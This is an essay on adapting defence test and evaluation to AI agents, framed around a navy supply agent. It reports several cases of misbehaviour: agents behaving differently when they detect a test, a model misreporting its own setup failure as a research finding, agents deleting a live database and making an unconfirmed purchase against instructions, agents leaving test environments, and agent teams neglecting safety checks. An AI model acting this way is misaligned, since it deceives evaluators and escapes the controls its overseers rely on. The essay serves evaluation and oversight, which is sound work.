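Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, varied a few factors of this kind. They reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data given to agents. Most models coped well with the failures and the new formats. Some models lost much more accuracy than others from rewording, although it seems the mildest of the three changes. The researchers compared each change separately with the original conditions, so the results don't reveal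 interactions. For example, an agent might handle either a reworded instruction or a failed tool but not both together.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Freeman, Robert and Wojton (2025) argue in *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* that test methods must evolve to deal with AI whose output varies. Repeated trials need little change, because defence testers already work with conditions that vary from one trial to the next, such as waves at sea.

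Suppose the supply agent succeeds in 90% of runs, independently each time. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.1⁸, which is practically 100%. Some benchmarks report the second figure, which shows what a model is capable of. A navy needs the first, because a correct order doesn't undo an earlier wrong one. For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the agent has to succeed in 98.7% of runs. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need 228 runs without a failure.

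Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. One benchmark had 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and the other had 26 customer service jobs for an airline. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

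(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. Scores also tend to be slightly too high with so few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2.

Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could do a task often failed to do it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Across models released over 24 months, this score rose moderately on the airline jobs and barely on the general tasks.

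Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random word choice. Runs still differed, for reasons such as rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the provider's servers. Testers who use a commercial model over the internet therefore cannot count on identical runs, even when they start from the same saved state.

The test oracle was also unreliable. Earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks. On the remaining 26, accuracy was higher and the agents' confidence appeared better calibrated, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right appear overconfident.

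The study used one set of agent software per benchmark, and newer models have come out since, but these show a similar gap on much simpler questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant. Much of that drop would appear even if errors were random, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time.

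Neither figure estimates how often these models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so the exam over-represents weak spots, as a directed search for collisions does. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which would matter less for an agent that reads stock databases than for one that reads scanned manuals. The exam also gives the models no tools and requires no sequence of actions.

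Testers can run repeated trials on AI agents almost exactly as they do on defence systems, provided that they reset the agent's memory between runs. O'Brien makes the same point about earlier prompts, which influence later answers if they remain in the model's context.

### When the system can tell that it is in a test

Before the navy accredits a simulator for the patrol boat, it checks whether the simulated sea resembles the real one. Testers of a language model also have to check whether it behaves better because it has detected the simulation, which isn't a concern with the boat. The supply agent might detect it because every supplier replies within a second, or because the stock database has no entries before last Tuesday.

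Models can also recognise test material simply because they have seen it before. O'Brien warns that questions from published benchmarks end up in training data along with their answers, and Rabanser and colleagues note that agents with web access can look answers up. Testers can solve most of this problem by writing new questions, but an agent could still recognise a new task as a test.

Suppose the agent recognises nine out of ten test jobs and always follows the purchasing rules when it does. The testers run 299 jobs and see no violations, which would normally put the violation rate below 1%. But the agent believes the job is real in only about 30 of those runs, and 30 runs without a violation can only put the rate for real jobs below about 10%. If it recognised every test, the 299 runs would give no evidence of how it behaves on real jobs, and neither would more runs of the same kind.

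Testers have to measure both whether an agent recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently, because recognition does no harm if behaviour stays the same. To measure recognition, they can mix records of test and real jobs and have the model rate how likely each is to be a test. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test job gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one. At 50% the model can't tell them apart, and at 100% it always can. Testers can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this gives only a minimum estimate of recognition, since an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

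Testers can measure how signs of a test affect an agent's behaviour by running the same jobs in two versions, one with obvious signs and one without. If the agent breaks the rules in 3 of 300 runs with the signs and in 15 of 300 without them, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The two versions have to be equally difficult. If testers make the simulated suppliers more realistic by having them reply late and in poor English, the agent may make more mistakes simply because the job is harder.

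The most natural way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. The navy could take 5,000 jobs that the current agent has already handled, give them to the new version with simulated suppliers, and count the violations. It would record the violation rate as a prediction and compare it with the rate after release. If the test found 10 violations and the first 5,000 real jobs produced 30, the real rate would be three times the predicted one. After several such comparisons, the navy could judge how much to trust the next prediction. The method is of little use for very rare violations, because one that occurs in 1 of 100,000 jobs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the test.

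When simulation is used to test agents, accreditation therefore has to cover the model as well as the simulator. It lapses when the model changes, because a new model may detect signs of simulation that the old one missed.

### Realistic work, judged by the people who do it

The research group Epoch AI ran something close to an operational test of AI models on its own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which models attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results against the criteria it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the round covered six models and 11 tasks.

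The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the results if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An automatic check that only confirmed the experiment ran and produced a report would probably have passed the work.

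A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a navy choosing between them from the index alone would have missed this gap. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

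With only eleven tasks, a model that fails all of them might still meet the standard on up to 24% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult, but it leaves a set of tasks that is harder than Epoch's work as a whole.

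The navy could use this approach with few changes. Supply officers would have to write the criteria and grade the results by hand, which is slow, but O'Brien also recommends panels of human experts for work that calls for judgement. Epoch's scores describe what models produce by themselves, whereas an operational test examines the unit and its equipment together. To run such a test, the navy would have to compare officers working with the agent against officers working without it, on both success and time. O'Brien lists both comparisons among the proposed factors.

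### Why safe agents made less safe teams

Testers of the patrol boat learned not to infer how the whole boat would behave from how its parts behaved. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested whether that lesson applies to AI agents. They gave the same job to either a single agent or a team of agents, with one manager and eight programmers, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times. All the agents ran on the same model.

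In one job, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made sure that no one could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them brings the average to $1,445. A budget of $1,000 pays for only 14 treatments, which would catch half the cases at best. The agents therefore had to choose what to sacrifice, and the teams gave up more safety:

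| Model | Sepsis cases caught by the team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points fewer |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points fewer |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points fewer |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points fewer |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point fewer |

In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview lost 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. A model's result on one job therefore did not predict its result on the other, and tests of single agents did not predict the results of either job.

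Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and attempted a fix.

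One weakness of that analysis is that the language model labelling the behaviour in each run was given the run's final result first. It had to support each label with a quotation, but a result showing that many patients went untreated may still have influenced what it looked for. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

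The evidence on remedies is better, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the outcome directly. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job but was unreliable overall. In the most dependable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer was responsible for meeting them and had authority to change anyone's files. This brought every model back to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis job, but one model stayed 8 points short on the recommender.

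The study covers only Anthropic's models, and it measures how agents resolve a forced conflict rather than how often teams fail at ordinary work. Treating every patient would also have earned a perfect safety score. Still, the study is direct evidence that the defence practice of testing the assembled system should apply unchanged to AI agents. If the navy splits its supply work among three agents, it should test them together and count how often any of them checks the combined plan.

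Under this remedy, the navy would give one agent broad authority over the others' work, and would then have to test how that agent uses it. An agent that stays within its assigned task is usually doing what its users want, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that agents which take initiative outside their task can also cause harm.

### Keeping the test inside its boundary

When the navy tests the patrol boat on a closed range, it clears more water than the test needs. If the boat travels at 15 metres per second, the crew takes 20 seconds to notice a fault and cut the engine, and the boat then drifts 100 metres, the boundary must be at least 400 metres from the nearest bystander. The crew can stop the boat with a control that the boat's software cannot override, and a safety officer who isn't responsible for the test schedule can call off the trial.

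In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments. The logic of range safety applies to such tests, but distance and reaction time offer no protection because an agent can send a message to an outside system in a fraction of a second, before a person watching could react. The boundary therefore has to block everything that testers have not specifically permitted, and the agent must not be able to change the mechanism that stops it. The test environment should contain only things that are of no use outside it, such as copies of databases and passwords that do not work on real systems. Rabanser and colleagues cite two failures by agents already in service that show why these precautions are needed. A coding assistant deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade it, and another agent made a purchase without obtaining the required confirmation.

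The other difference is volume, since the patrol boat has ten encounters a day and a developer may run an agent a million times. If the agent tries to cross the boundary in one run out of 10,000, that makes about 100 attempts. If a barrier has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A second barrier helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and the same applies to the boat's planner and monitor.

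Strict containment also makes a test less realistic. A supply agent with no working connection to any supplier has good reason to suspect that it is being tested. The navy could increase the risk in steps, as the X-62A team did. The agent would first work with simulated suppliers, then read real websites, then draft emails for an officer to send. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a closed pilot into service. The navy could set minimum scores for each step. The principle of range safety therefore applies to AI agents, but its barriers need to be redesigned.

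### Outside assessors and government testers

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside assessors, with limits on what the assessors may publish. Government weapons testers also face such limits because many of their findings are secret. The two arrangements differ more in who receives the full results and what those people can do with them.

A weapons maker cannot refuse the operational test that US law requires or choose who runs it. The results go to officials outside the company, including the one who decides whether to field the weapon. An assessor admitted by an AI company depends on the company for access, and the company normally decides whether to release the model. If the assessor finds a serious fault, the only people who learn of it may be those with a commercial reason to release the model.

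Limits on publication can also distort what outsiders learn from published reports. Suppose assessors examine 100 agents and find serious faults in 20, and the developers remove the fault from five of those reports without marking the cut. Readers then see 85 clean reports, of which five, or 6%, omit a serious fault that the assessors found. If developers had to mark every cut, readers would at least know which reports to treat with caution. A rule that sends the uncut version to a regulator would go further, because findings kept from the public could still inform the decision to release the agent.

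Independent testing therefore needs adapting to serve the same purpose for AI agents. Assessors with access to a company's models and staff have much of what defence testers ask for in their contracts. The navy would still want to test the agent on its own reserved set of supply jobs, which neither the developer nor its assessors had seen, and to have its own officer decide whether the agent may place orders.
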